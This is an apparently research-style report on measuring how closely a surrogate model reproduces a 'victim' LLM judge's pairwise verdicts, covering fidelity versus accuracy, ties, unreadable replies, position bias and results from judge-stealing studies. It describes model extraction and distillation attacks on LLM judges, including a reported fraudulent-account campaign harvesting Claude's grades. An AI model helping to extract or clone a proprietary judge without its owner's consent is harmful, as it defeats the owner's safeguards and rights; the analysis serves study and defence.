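# Measuring agreement between a surrogate model and a victim LLM judge on pairwise preferences

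## Victim judges, surrogates and what counts as a faithful copy

Preference agreement measures how closely one automated judge reproduces the decisions of another. The judges are usually large language models (LLMs). Each judge reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better response. Developers use LLM judges because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, the approach scales to large evaluation sets without human annotation. When someone builds a second model to give the same verdicts as the first, the usual test is to give both models the same response pairs and count how often their verdicts match. How to interpret that count depends on what the copy is for, and research on copying models offers several definitions of success that give different results in practice.

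### How a judge reaches a verdict

*JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to copy LLM judges, describes the format of judging prompts and replies. The prompt typically contains the user's query, one or more candidate responses, the criteria to apply and sometimes a reference answer. The reply is a verdict, with or without an explanation. Because the prompt includes the criteria, the same model can judge cooking advice in one call and computer code in the next. The drawback is that the output may shift with the wording of the prompt, the order of the responses and the randomness of text generation.

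Judging comes in three forms. In pointwise judging the model sees one response and gives it a score, for instance from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging it sees two and chooses between them, and in listwise judging it orders a whole set from best to worst. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise judging with the collection of preferences for training models, and pointwise judging with work that needs an absolute mark, such as grading students. The pairwise form has a compact definition in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025). It is a function that takes an instruction $i$ and two responses $r_m$ and $r_n$ and returns a choice:

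$$f_{\text{pair}}: (i, r_m, r_n) \mapsto s, \quad s \in \{m, n\}.$$

Sun and colleagues used a pairwise prompt instructing the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to finish with a single digit: 1 if the first assistant did better, 2 if the second did, 3 for a tie. Suppose the instruction is "Why does the Moon have phases?" The first response attributes them to the Earth's shadow. The second explains that the Moon's orbit changes how much of its sunlit half faces the Earth. A competent judge ends its reply with 2. That digit is the pairwise verdict, and preference agreement is calculated from the verdict alone, not the reasoning before it.

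A reward model does the same job by another route. It is a network that takes a query $q$ and a response $a$ and returns a number $R(q,a)$. Developers train it on pairs in which one response, $a^+$, was preferred to another, $a^-$, commonly by minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(q,a^+) - R(q,a^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's reward rises above the other's. The resulting scores serve as feedback when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning. A reward model usually gives no explanation, and its criteria come from its training data instead of a prompt. But whoever compares its two scores and takes the higher has a pairwise verdict, so preference agreement applies to reward models and prompted judges alike.

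### Victims and surrogates

The victim judge is the judge whose verdicts someone wants to reproduce, and the surrogate is the model meant to reproduce them. Usually a developer collects the victim's verdicts on many inputs and trains a smaller model to predict them, but an existing model chosen as a stand-in is also a surrogate.

"Victim" and "surrogate" come from research on model extraction, the reconstruction of a model from its answers to queries. The vocabulary took a few years to settle. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the founding paper of the field, used "target model" for the model and "victims" for the people who owned one. In the same year, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) applied "victim" to the model itself, at one point in quotation marks, and called the copy a "substitute".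 *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) called the copy a "surrogate model", and *Stealing Black-Box Functionality Using The Deep Neural Tree Architecture* (2020) called it a "clone". This report calls a copied judge a victim whether or not its owner consented, so a company that trains a small copy of its own judge also has a victim judge.

Cost is the most obvious reason to want a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues listed avoiding query charges first among the motives for extraction, at a time when Google's minimum price was 50 US cents per thousand predictions. Copying a model to save money can also be lawful. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says AI laboratories routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Several smaller judge models already exist, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) names Auto-J, JudgeLM and Prometheus 2. But it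 presents them as attempts to improve LLM judges' agreement with human preferences, which is a different goal from matching one particular judge.

A second reason is to study a closed judge, which outsiders can query but whose weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, they cannot inspect. Researchers can inspect and probe a surrogate on their own machine as often as they like. The clone in *Stealing Black-Box Functionality* is meant partly to give a human expert some insight into the black box's internal logic. Findings about a surrogate apply to the victim only to the extent that the two are alike in the relevant respect.

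In February 2026 Anthropic accused three other laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract capabilities from its Claude models. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to one of them, DeepSeek, and said that operation's targets included grading tasks that made Claude act as a reward model. This suggests that a judge's grades are worth taking, but Anthropic is an interested party, and its account does not establish that anyone built a surrogate judge, since grades can also be used to train a model that does no judging.

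When theft is not in question, much the same activity is called knowledge distillation, with the victim as the "teacher" and the surrogate as the "student". *Isolation and Induction* (2023) observes that attacks that steal a model's function usually follow the distillation framework. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) reports "average top-1 agreement", the share of test inputs on which student and teacher give the highest probability to the same label. If the inputs are response pairs and the labels are "first" and "second", this is preference agreement.

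A copy with enough capacity to match the original does not always end up identical to it. Stanton and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another of the same design on handwritten digits, and the two agreed more than 99% of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred categories, a larger network agreed far less often with a teacher of its own design, even after they enlarged the training set with synthetic images. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found agreement always short of 100%. A surrogate will therefore generally disagree with its victim on some inputs, and one needs a way to decide which disagreements matter.

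### Three definitions of success

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) introduced the definitions that most later work relies on. Here, $O$ is the victim and $\hat{O}$ is the surrogate.

The most demanding is functional equivalence, which requires the two models to give identical outputs on every possible input:

$$\hat{O}(x) = O(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

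"Every" includes inputs that no user would ever send. Jagielski and colleagues dismiss a still stricter standard, identical weights, as a strawman. In the common type of network they consider, multiplying everything that enters a neuron by a positive number and dividing everything that leaves it by the same number does not change the network's outputs. Many sets of weights therefore compute the same function, and no one can tell them apart by querying the network.

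Fidelity relaxes "every input" to "inputs of a stated kind":

$$\Pr_{x \sim D_F}\big[S(\hat{O}(x), O(x))\big].$$

Here $D_F$ is a probability distribution over inputs, and $S$ is a similarity function that decides whether two outputs match. Fidelity is the probability that the two models' outputs on $x$ match when $x$ is drawn from $D_F$. The definition doesn't specify $D_F$ or $S$, so both must be chosen before fidelity can be computed. Jagielski and colleagues use label agreement for $S$, which means the outputs match if both models rank the same label highest.

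Task accuracy compares the surrogate with the correct answer $y$ on the task's own distribution $D_A$:

$$\Pr_{(x,y) \sim D_A}\big[\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = y\big],$$

where $\arg\max$ picks out the label with the highest probability. The victim does not appear in this formula. It may have supplied the training labels, but it plays no part in the marking.

Preference agreement is the second definition applied to a judge. The input $x$ is an instruction with two responses in a given order, the output is the pairwise verdict, and $S$ is label agreement, so the outputs match when the verdicts are the same. $D_F$ is the test distribution, the population of prompts and response pairs that the test pairs come from. The share of test pairs with matching verdicts estimates the fidelity. Sun and colleagues define preference agreement this way, though they label it "Acc", for accuracy. Since their reference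 is the victim's verdict and not a correct answer, a high value means high fidelity but does not show how often either judge is right.

A copy's measured fidelity can vary widely with the choice of $D_F$. Tramèr and colleagues computed two error rates for each copy, one on a test set that resembled the training data and one on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. Jagielski and colleagues later extracted copies of a clothing-image classifier several times, varying the randomness in training, and reported 93.4% fidelity on ordinary test images but 60.2% on uniformly random ones. A surrogate judge's fidelity is likewise defined only for a particular distribution of pairs.

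Fidelity is also easier to measure than task accuracy, which may explain some of its appeal. Measuring accuracy requires human labels or a known answer to establish which response is actually better, while measuring fidelity requires only the victim's verdict, which can be obtained for almost any pair of responses.

### When the victim is wrong

Fidelity and accuracy conflict when the victim makes mistakes. If a victim judge compares 100 response pairs with two possible verdicts and picks the worse response on 20 of them, a surrogate that copies every verdict has 100% fidelity and 80% task accuracy. A surrogate that is always right has 100% task accuracy but only 80% fidelity, because it disagrees with the victim on those 20 pairs.

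An 80% fidelity can also hide much worse judges. With two verdicts, a surrogate that disagrees with a mistaken victim must be right, and one that disagrees with a correct victim must be wrong. What matters is where the 20 disagreements fall:

| Surrogate | Correct verdicts copied (of 80) | Errors copied (of 20) | Fidelity | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every verdict | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |
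| Is always right | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Corrects 10 errors, adds 10 of its own | 70 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Copies every error, adds 20 of its own | 60 | 20 | 80% | 60% |

The last three surrogates have the same preference agreement with the victim, and their accuracies run from 60% to 100%. Nothing in the agreement rate distinguishes them. (If the judges may also declare a tie, a surrogate can disagree with a mistaken victim and still be wrong, which loosens the connection further.)

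On the same test pairs, a surrogate's fidelity and accuracy can differ by at most the victim's error rate. Both measures count the pairs that the victim and surrogate both get right. They differ only on pairs the victim gets wrong, where fidelity rewards the same mistake and accuracy rewards the correct answer. This is why the distinction is easy to overlook in work on image classifiers. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the victim was 95.75% accurate, and the best copy scored 93.29% on accuracy and 93.99% on fidelity, a difference of only 0.7 percentage points. A judge that errs on a fifth of its pairs allows a gap of up to 20 percentage points.

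The right measure depends on what the surrogate is for. Jagielski and colleagues link accuracy to theft, where the attacker wants a model that does the job, and fidelity to what they call reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to find the victim's weaknesses. The same distinction applies to judges even when there is no attacker. A company that needs a cheap judge to rank chatbots would presumably welcome a surrogate that corrects the victim's mistakes. A researcher studying which bad answers the victim rewards would find that surrogate useless, because it doesn't reproduce those mistakes.

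In distillation research, student models are sometimes more accurate than the teachers that trained them, and people have taken this as a sign that distillation works well. Stanton and colleagues point out that a student can outperform its teacher only if it fails to match it perfectly. In one of their experiments, where the student and teacher had the same architecture, more distillation data raised agreement with the teacher but lowered accuracy on the test set. A better score against human labels is therefore not evidence that a surrogate is more faithful to the victim judge, and may be evidence that it is less faithful.

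### Why no test can establish functional equivalence

No feasible test can show that a surrogate matches an LLM judge on every input, so fidelity remains relative to some distribution. The number of possible inputs is finite, because a model reads only so much text, but it is far too large to test exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of just 100 pieces, and a pairwise input contains two responses and a prompt. For any feasible set of test pairs, a second judge could give the victim's verdict on every pair in the set and the opposite verdict on some pair outside it. A perfect test score therefore cannot distinguish a faithful copy from such a judge.

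Real networks may be smoother than the contrived impostor, but a guarantee based on that smoothness comes from an assumption about networks and not from the test. Jagielski and colleagues prove that even networks of modest size can behave like the impostor. Their two-layer networks of width $3k$ return a non-zero value on at most a fraction $p^{-k}$ of the input space, where $p$ is the number of values each input feature can take. Finding that region by querying takes on the order of $p^k$ queries in the worst case. For 8-bit pixels $p$ is 256, so a network with $k = 10$, which is only 30 neurons wide, could require about $10^{24}$ queries. They also show that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even given all the weights of both, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. These worst-case results do not show that any actual judge has such a region,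 but they do show that equivalence does not follow from matching outputs alone.

Researchers who have credibly claimed equivalence knew something about the victim's form. The clearest case is logistic regression, a simple classifier that weighs each input feature and adds the results. With $d$ features it has $d+1$ unknown parameters, and Tramèr and colleagues note that $d+1$ random queries will with high probability give enough equations to solve for them, provided the service returns exact confidence values. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, did something comparable for small neural networks. They recovered the weights of a 100,000-parameter network so precisely that the copy's output differed from the victim's by at most $2^{-25}$ on any input. They needed to know the victim's architecture and receive its raw numerical output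 at high precision, and neither is available from a judge that replies with a single digit.

Carlini and colleagues also give a weaker definition that a test can support. Two models $f$ and $g$ are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set $S$ of inputs if

$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Under this definition, the surrogate's outputs lie within $\varepsilon$ of the victim's on all but a share $\delta$ of $S$. Pairwise verdicts are either the same or different, so $\varepsilon$ is of little use for them. If we code the verdicts as 0 and 1 and set $\varepsilon$ to zero, the definition requires the surrogate to give the victim's verdict on at least a share $1-\delta$ of the pairs in $S$. This is a claim about fidelity because it sets a lower bound on preference agreement over a stated set of pairs.

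## How two models' verdicts become an agreement rate

An agreement rate depends on choices made before the matching verdicts are counted, from how to collect response pairs to how to read a verdict out of each reply. These choices can change the rate by more than ten percentage points even when both models stay the same, so two rates are comparable only if they are based on the same choices.

### From response pairs to a count

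Sun and colleagues built their test pairs from instructions in two public collections, Alpaca and GPT4All. For each instruction, they collected one response from each of three models chosen at random from a pool of 25, which gives three possible pairs. The pool ranged from an open model with 0.6 billion parameters to GPT-4.1, so many pairs presumably included a strong answer and a weak one.

The researcher then fixes the judging prompt, because the victim can give different verdicts under a different prompt. Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), who trained open models on GPT-4's judgments in *JudgeLM*, found that adding a reference answer to the prompt changed GPT-4's scores and judgments on most of their samples. A surrogate that matches the victim under one prompt may therefore match it less well under another.

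Decoding settings also belong in the record, especially temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each next piece of text. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable piece. Arize's *Pairwise Evaluator*, a guide to building a pairwise judge in the company's Phoenix software, uses 0. The exact model version belongs in the record too. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study of LLM judges, that later versions of GPT-4 may not reproduce their examples.

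Both models then judge the same pairs. Sun and colleagues queried their victims in advance and stored the verdicts, so they compared every surrogate against the same set. This saves money and makes the comparison fair, but it keeps only one verdict per prompt, even where the victim would answer differently if queried again.

Finally, a program extracts a verdict from each reply and compares the two models. Let $v_i$ be the victim's verdict on pair $i$, $s_i$ the surrogate's verdict and $N$ the number of pairs. Sun and colleagues compute

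$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i = v_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formula leaves open what counts as a verdict and when two verdicts are the same.

### Ties

Suppose both models have judged 1,000 pairs. The victim answers "first" on 430 of them, "second" on 430 and "tie" on 140. The surrogate never answers "tie". It matches 385 of the victim's "first" verdicts and 385 of the victim's "second" verdicts, and it picks each position half the time on the victim's 140 ties.

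| | Surrogate: first | Surrogate: second | Surrogate: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim: first | 385 | 45 | 0 | 430 |
| Victim: second | 45 | 385 | 0 | 430 |
| Victim: tie | 70 | 70 | 0 | 140 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |

If a tie counts as a third verdict, the surrogate disagrees with the victim on all 140 of the victim's ties, and agreement is $770/1000 = 77\%$. If a tie against a preference earns half credit, those pairs add 70 to the 770 matches, and agreement is $840/1000 = 84\%$. If the researcher drops the victim's ties, 860 pairs remain and agreement is $770/860 = 89.5\%$, which is 12.5 percentage points above the first rate for the same two sets of verdicts.

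Half-credit scoring codes "first" as 1, "tie" as ½ and "second" as 0, then gives each pair a score of $1 - |s_i - v_i|$. Matching verdicts score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. A tie against a preference scores ½, because a judge that broke its tie with a coin flip would match the other judge's preference half the time. Benchmarks use a similar rule to rank chatbots. For example, *LaoBench* (2025), a test of language models in Lao, gives each chatbot half a win when the judge declares a tie. That rule scores the chatbots rather than the judge, so it is a precedent for the coding but not for using it to measure agreement.

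Zheng and colleagues reported their results under two of these conventions. One kept ties as a third verdict, and the other kept only pairs on which both judges stated a preference. They applied both to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, agreed on 66% of 3,062 votes with ties included and on 95% of 1,712 votes without them. These figures imply about 1,040 disagreements in the full set, of which fewer than 100 were cases of the two judges preferring opposite responses. In the others, one judge had a preference and the other had a tie. (Their ties include pairs on which a judge changed its verdict when the responses swapped places.)

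Dropping ties can also make judges look more alike than they are, because a judge that declares a tie whenever a comparison is difficult is then scored only on the easier ones. In the same data, GPT-4 agreed with human voters on 64% of votes and Claude-v1 on 53%. Without ties the rates were 87% and 84%, but GPT-4's rate was based on 1,944 votes and Claude's on 1,475, because Claude gave fewer clear preferences. Zheng and colleagues noticed this difference and counted it in GPT-4's favour.

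The convention for ties can change which of two surrogates scores higher. Suppose a second surrogate, unlike the one in the table, sometimes declares ties. Of the victim's 430 "first" verdicts, it matches 345, contradicts 45 and calls 40 ties, and the counts are the same for the "second" verdicts. It also matches 100 of the victim's 140 ties. If ties count as a third verdict, the second surrogate scores higher, 79% to 77%. If the researcher drops every pair on which either model declares a tie, it matches 690 of 780 pairs, or 88.5%, which is lower than the original surrogate's 89.5%. If the researcher drops only the victim's ties, its rate falls to $690/860 = 80.2\%$. "Excluding ties" is therefore an incomplete description unless it specifies which model's ties are excluded.

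The three-verdict count is the most direct measure of fidelity, because fidelity concerns the victim's outputs and a tie is one of them. Dropping ties suits someone who will use the surrogate only where the victim has a clear preference. If a paper prints all nine cells of the table, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

The number of ties depends partly on the instructions. Sun and colleagues instruct the judge in their pairwise prompt to select a tie instead of forcing a preference when two responses perform similarly, while Zheng and colleagues asked their human voters to use the tie button sparingly. A prompt with no tie option removes the question of how to code ties, but the judge must pick a winner on pairs it would have called equal, and the surrogate has to reproduce those picks too.

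### Replies without a readable verdict

A judge sometimes fails to give its verdict in the required format. When Zheng and colleagues used Vicuna-13B, a small open model, as a judge, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs had the wrong format, depending on the prompt. It often wrote a sentence such as "Answer A is better than answer B", which their program could not easily parse. The failures stopped after they retrained the model as a classifier that could only output one of three labels.

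The researcher can count an unreadable reply as a mismatch, drop the pair, ask again or record a tie. Suppose a surrogate gives 100 unreadable replies on 1,000 pairs and matches the victim on 720 of the other 900. Agreement is 72% if the failures count as mismatches and 80% if the researcher drops them. The 72% figure reflects how the surrogate would perform in use, while the 80% figure covers only its readable replies and will overstate its agreement if the failures fall mostly on difficult pairs. When the victim's reply is unreadable, there is no verdict to match, so dropping the pair or asking again makes more sense.

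Current tools often turn failures into ties. *LaoBench* repeats the query once after an invalid reply and records a tie if the second reply is also invalid. Arize's basic evaluator labels a malformed reply "invalid" but scores it 0, the same as a tie. Its more careful version asks the judge in both orders and declares a tie unless the two answers agree, so an unexpected value in either answer also produces a tie. These defaults do little harm when comparing chatbots, since a tie favours neither side, but they can create false matches when measuring preference agreement. If the victim gives a genuine tie and the surrogate's reply is unreadable, the program records two ties and counts them as a match.

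Zhu and colleagues instead left the agreement rate blank for an untrained Vicuna-13B, which failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of their questions.

Some of Sun and colleagues' results are hard to explain without format failures. One surrogate, trained with a rival method, agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on only 1.9% of pairs. They do not state how they count unreadable replies. Either the surrogate's replies were mostly unreadable and counted as mismatches, or it answered "tie" almost every time and the victim rarely did. Another surrogate, trained only to score single responses, matched GPT-5.4 on 17.1% of pairs. It had learned to end its replies with a score, so malformed verdicts seem the more likely cause. In both cases, a researcher would want to know the failure rate before concluding that the surrogate's preferences differed from the victim's.

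### Verdicts asked for and verdicts derived

A researcher can have a prompted judge score each response in a separate query instead of asking it which response is better. The response with the higher score is then the judge's preferred one, as with a reward model, and equal scores count as a tie.

A victim's direct verdict does not always match the verdict derived from its scores. Sun and colleagues found that the two matched 88.7% of the time on average across their victims, and that smaller models in the Qwen3 family were less consistent. So if a researcher asks the victim for verdicts directly but derives the surrogate's from scores, a surrogate that had copied all of the victim's scores would still reach only about 89% agreement. The 11 points of disagreement would come from the difference in method, but the researcher could easily mistake them for a failure to copy.

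Much of the difference between the routes may come from ties. A whole-number scale from 1 to 10 has so few values that two decent responses will often get the same score. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's pairwise verdicts with verdicts derived from its single-answer grades. On the opening questions of MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part questions, the two methods agreed on 70% of 1,138 votes with ties included and on 97% of 662 votes without them. GPT-4 preferred opposite responses in only about 20 of the roughly 340 disagreements.

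Reward models usually have the contrary problem. The reward model that Sun and colleagues used as a victim gives continuous scores, so exact ties should be rare, and a difference of 0.001 produces a preference just as a difference of 3 does. A researcher can call small differences ties, but then has to choose a threshold, and the agreement rate will depend on it. (Comparing the scores themselves would avoid the threshold, at the price of no longer measuring agreement between verdicts.)

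Zhu and colleagues combined pairwise comparison with scoring. Their judges read both responses in one prompt and score each, and the response with the higher score wins. The order of the responses can still influence the verdict, because the judge sees both in the same prompt. Scoring each response in a separate query avoids this problem, because the judge never sees the other response.

### Position bias

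Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues describe a case where GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It preferred the first answer, which it described as more detailed and wider in range. When they swapped the answers, GPT-4 preferred the other one, which now came first, and gave the same reasons.

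To measure position bias, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions twice, then gave each pair of similar answers to three judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, favoured the first answer on 30% and favoured the second on 5%. GPT-3.5 was consistent on 46% of pairs and Claude-v1 on 24%. Claude favoured the first answer on 75% of pairs, but part of this was a preference for the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, that share fell to 11%, and Claude favoured the second answer more often than the first.

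These pairs were difficult by design, since the same model had written both answers. The bias almost disappeared when one answer was clearly better. GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model. Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% on mathematics and coding to 36% on the humanities. GPT-4's verdict changed with the order of the answers about 14% of the time on Zhu and colleagues' more varied pairs.

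All of these judges date from 2023, and newer ones may be less susceptible. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists the scale of position bias as 5–15% in a summary table but does not measure it, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

Zheng and colleagues describe two remedies for position bias. The conservative one asks the judge about each pair in both orders and declares a tie unless the same response wins both times. The other needs half as many queries because it shows each pair once, in a random order, and relies on the bias to cancel out over many pairs. Arize randomises the order by default and recommends querying in both orders for high-stakes evaluations, while *LaoBench* queries in both orders and averages the two outcomes.

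These remedies are meant to stop position bias from distorting a comparison between chatbots. But a faithful surrogate should reproduce the victim's position bias, because that bias is part of the victim's behaviour.

### What merging the two orders hides

With two responses $a$ and $b$, there are two ordered prompts, one showing $a$ first and the other showing $b$ first. Let $v_i^{ab}$ and $v_i^{ba}$ be the victim's verdicts on them, recorded as the response chosen and not as the position, and let $s_i^{ab}$ and $s_i^{ba}$ be the surrogate's. Agreement on the ordered prompts is

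$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i^{ab} = v_i^{ab}] + \mathbf{1}[s_i^{ba} = v_i^{ba}]\Big).$$

The alternative is to merge each model's two verdicts before comparing the models. Let $m$ be the conservative rule, which returns the response that won in both orders and otherwise returns a tie. Merged agreement is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[m(s_i^{ab}, s_i^{ba}) = m(v_i^{ab}, v_i^{ba})\big].$$

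These can give very different results. Take a victim that judges 100 pairs in both orders. On 70 pairs it prefers the same response each time, and on the other 30 it picks whichever response comes first. Three surrogates all copy the 70 consistent verdicts and differ only on the remaining 30 pairs:

| Surrogate's behaviour on the 30 pairs | Agreement on ordered prompts | Agreement after merging |
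|---|---|---|
| Picks whichever response comes first | 100% | 100% |
| Picks whichever response comes second | 70% | 100% |
| Picks the same response in both orders | 85% | 70% |

A surrogate with the opposite bias contradicts the victim on all 60 ordered prompts from those pairs. Merging turns both models' inconsistent verdicts into matching ties, so the surrogate appears to be a perfect copy. The surrogate without position bias gets the lowest merged score because it prefers one response where the victim has a tie. If the researcher then drops the victim's ties, only the 70 consistent pairs remain and all three surrogates score 100%.

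If both models see each pair in the same random order, the expected agreement rates are those in the middle column of the table. If the program shuffles separately for each model, the victim's choice on the 30 biased pairs depends on an order that is independent of the surrogate's, so each of the three surrogates matches it half the time. All three then have an expected agreement of 85%, including the one that copied the victim exactly. Arize derives the order from the text of the two responses, so the same inputs always appear in the same order. Using this kind of shuffle for both judges avoids the problem.

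Randomising the order of the responses cancels position bias out of a chatbot's win rate, but not out of an agreement rate. A win rate adds up verdicts over many pairs, so an undeserved win for a chatbot on one pair can offset an undeserved loss on another. An agreement rate counts the pairs on which the two models give the same verdict, and a mismatch on one pair cannot offset a mismatch on another.

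Results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that real surrogates can differ from their victims in this way. Their largest model agreed with GPT-4 on 89.03% of the validation pairs, but they had checked and re-annotated the validation labels to match human preferences, so this figure does not measure agreement with GPT-4's unedited verdicts. When they swapped the responses, GPT-4 favoured the first position on 6.10% of pairs and the second on 8.10%, while their model favoured the first on 5.55% and the second on 3.09%. The victim leaned slightly towards the second response and the surrogate towards the first. GPT-4's verdict changed with the order on about 14.2% of pairs and the surrogate's on 8.6%, so on at least 5.5% of pairs the victim was inconsistent and the surrogate was not. Zhu and colleagues present the greater consistency as an improvement, which it is for a judge, but not for a surrogate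 meant to copy GPT-4's verdicts.

They also trained two versions of a smaller model, one that gave its scores before its explanation and one that explained first. The versions agreed with the reference labels at nearly the same rate, on 75.87% and 75.54% of pairs. But the scores-first model favoured the first position on 19.83% of pairs and the second on 6.72%, a gap of about 13 points, compared with 4.5 points for the explanation-first model. This difference in position bias can't be inferred from the agreement rates.

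Comparing overall bias rates helps, but two judges can each favour the first position on 10% of pairs without doing so on the same pairs. A stricter test is to keep the ordered verdicts and sort each model's verdicts on each pair into one of four patterns: $a$ wins both times, $b$ wins both times, the first position wins both times, or the second position wins both times. (There are nine patterns if the judges can declare ties.) The researcher then takes only the pairs where the victim follows position and counts how often the surrogate follows the same position. In the example above, the count is 30 out of 30 for the surrogate that copied the bias and zero for the other two.

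## Agreement rates that surrogates have reached

Small models trained on the outputs of much larger judges have typically matched 74% to 91% of those judges' pairwise verdicts. Most of the evidence comes from Sun et al. (2026) and Zhu et al. (2023). Both studies also include results far from their headline figures, including some too low for a difference in preferences to plausibly explain.

### Five victims and two small surrogates

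Sun and colleagues used five victims. Four were prompted judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and two models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The fifth was UniRRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-generated instructions with responses, and GPT4All, a set of 437,000 prompts gathered from public datasets. The stored verdicts covered 18,000 prompts for GPT-5.4, 10,000 from each set for Claude, and 2,000 for every other combination of victim and set.

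Each prompt came with three responses from the pool of 25 models. The pool includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Claude sometimes judged its own responses. If the researchers drew the models uniformly, about 8% of pairs included one. A surrogate must also copy any preference Claude has for its own text.

They then fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B (about 1.7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion), on the victims' outputs. The table shows preference agreement for their training method and for a baseline trained on randomly sampled examples.

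| Victim | Prompts | Qwen3-1.7B, main method | Qwen3-1.7B, random sampling | Llama-3.2-1B, main method | Llama-3.2-1B, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Alpaca | 77.1% | 56.3% | 73.6% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT4All | 78.3% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Alpaca | 76.2% | 78.9% | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT4All | 81.3% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alpaca | 83.8% | 82.7% | 80.8% | 76.7% |
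| Qwen3-235B | GPT4All | 85.8% | 79.4% | 84.2% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Alpaca | 85.0% | 82.6% | 83.6% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT4All | 87.0% | 82.9% | 85.7% | 79.2% |
| UniRRM | Alpaca | 83.6% | 76.7% | 76.6% | 66.2% |

The best result, 87.0% agreement with DeepSeek V4 Pro, is the one in the abstract. Under the main method, Qwen3-1.7B did better than the smaller Llama model in every row, though by only 0.2 percentage points with Claude as the judge on GPT4All.

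Random sampling beat the main method on Alpaca with Claude as the judge, by 2.6 points with Qwen3-1.7B and 1.3 points with Llama. These were the main method's only losses in 64 comparisons with four baselines on the prompted judges. Sun and colleagues call the exceptions marginal and do not explain them. In five of the table's 18 comparisons with random sampling, the main method either led by less than three points or lost.

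For the reward model, the main method reached an agreement rate of 83.6%, compared with 77.7% for the strongest baseline. The difference is 5.9 percentage points, which is reported as a relative advantage of 7.5%.

### Larger surrogates and written reasoning

Sun and colleagues also trained surrogates of six sizes from the Qwen3 family. The victim appears to be GPT-5.4, since several of the 1.7B model's results are identical to those in the main experiment. These are the rates when training adjusted all of a surrogate's weights:

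| Surrogate | Alpaca | GPT4All |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78.1% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.4% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.7% | 86.2% |

Most of the improvement in agreement comes between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A model eight times larger than the 4B model gains 2.4 points on Alpaca and loses 1.2 on GPT4All. The 14B model's drop to 80.7% probably has more to do with its training run than its size, because fine-tuning only a small set of added weights brought the same model to 85.6%.

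Agreement on complete rankings of three responses kept rising over the same range, from 69.2% at 4B to 78.2% at 32B on Alpaca and from 71.5% to 80.4% on GPT4All. Sun and colleagues suggest that pairwise verdicts level off earlier because they are coarse, which leaves a larger model less room to improve. This explanation fits the ranking results, but inconsistency in GPT-5.4's verdicts would also limit agreement for surrogates of any size.

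The small surrogates agreed with GPT-5.4 much more often in a separate experiment, where GPT-5.4 wrote out its reasoning before its judgment and the surrogates trained on both the reasoning and the verdicts. Qwen3-1.7B reached 87.7% agreement on Alpaca and 88.6% on GPT4All, about ten points above its results in the main experiment. It isn't clear how much of this gain came from copying the judge more accurately. Reasoning first may change GPT-5.4's verdicts, and Sun and colleagues do not specify which verdicts they used as the reference here. If they used the ones given after reasoning, the surrogate was copying a somewhat different and possibly more predictable judge.

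### Very low rates

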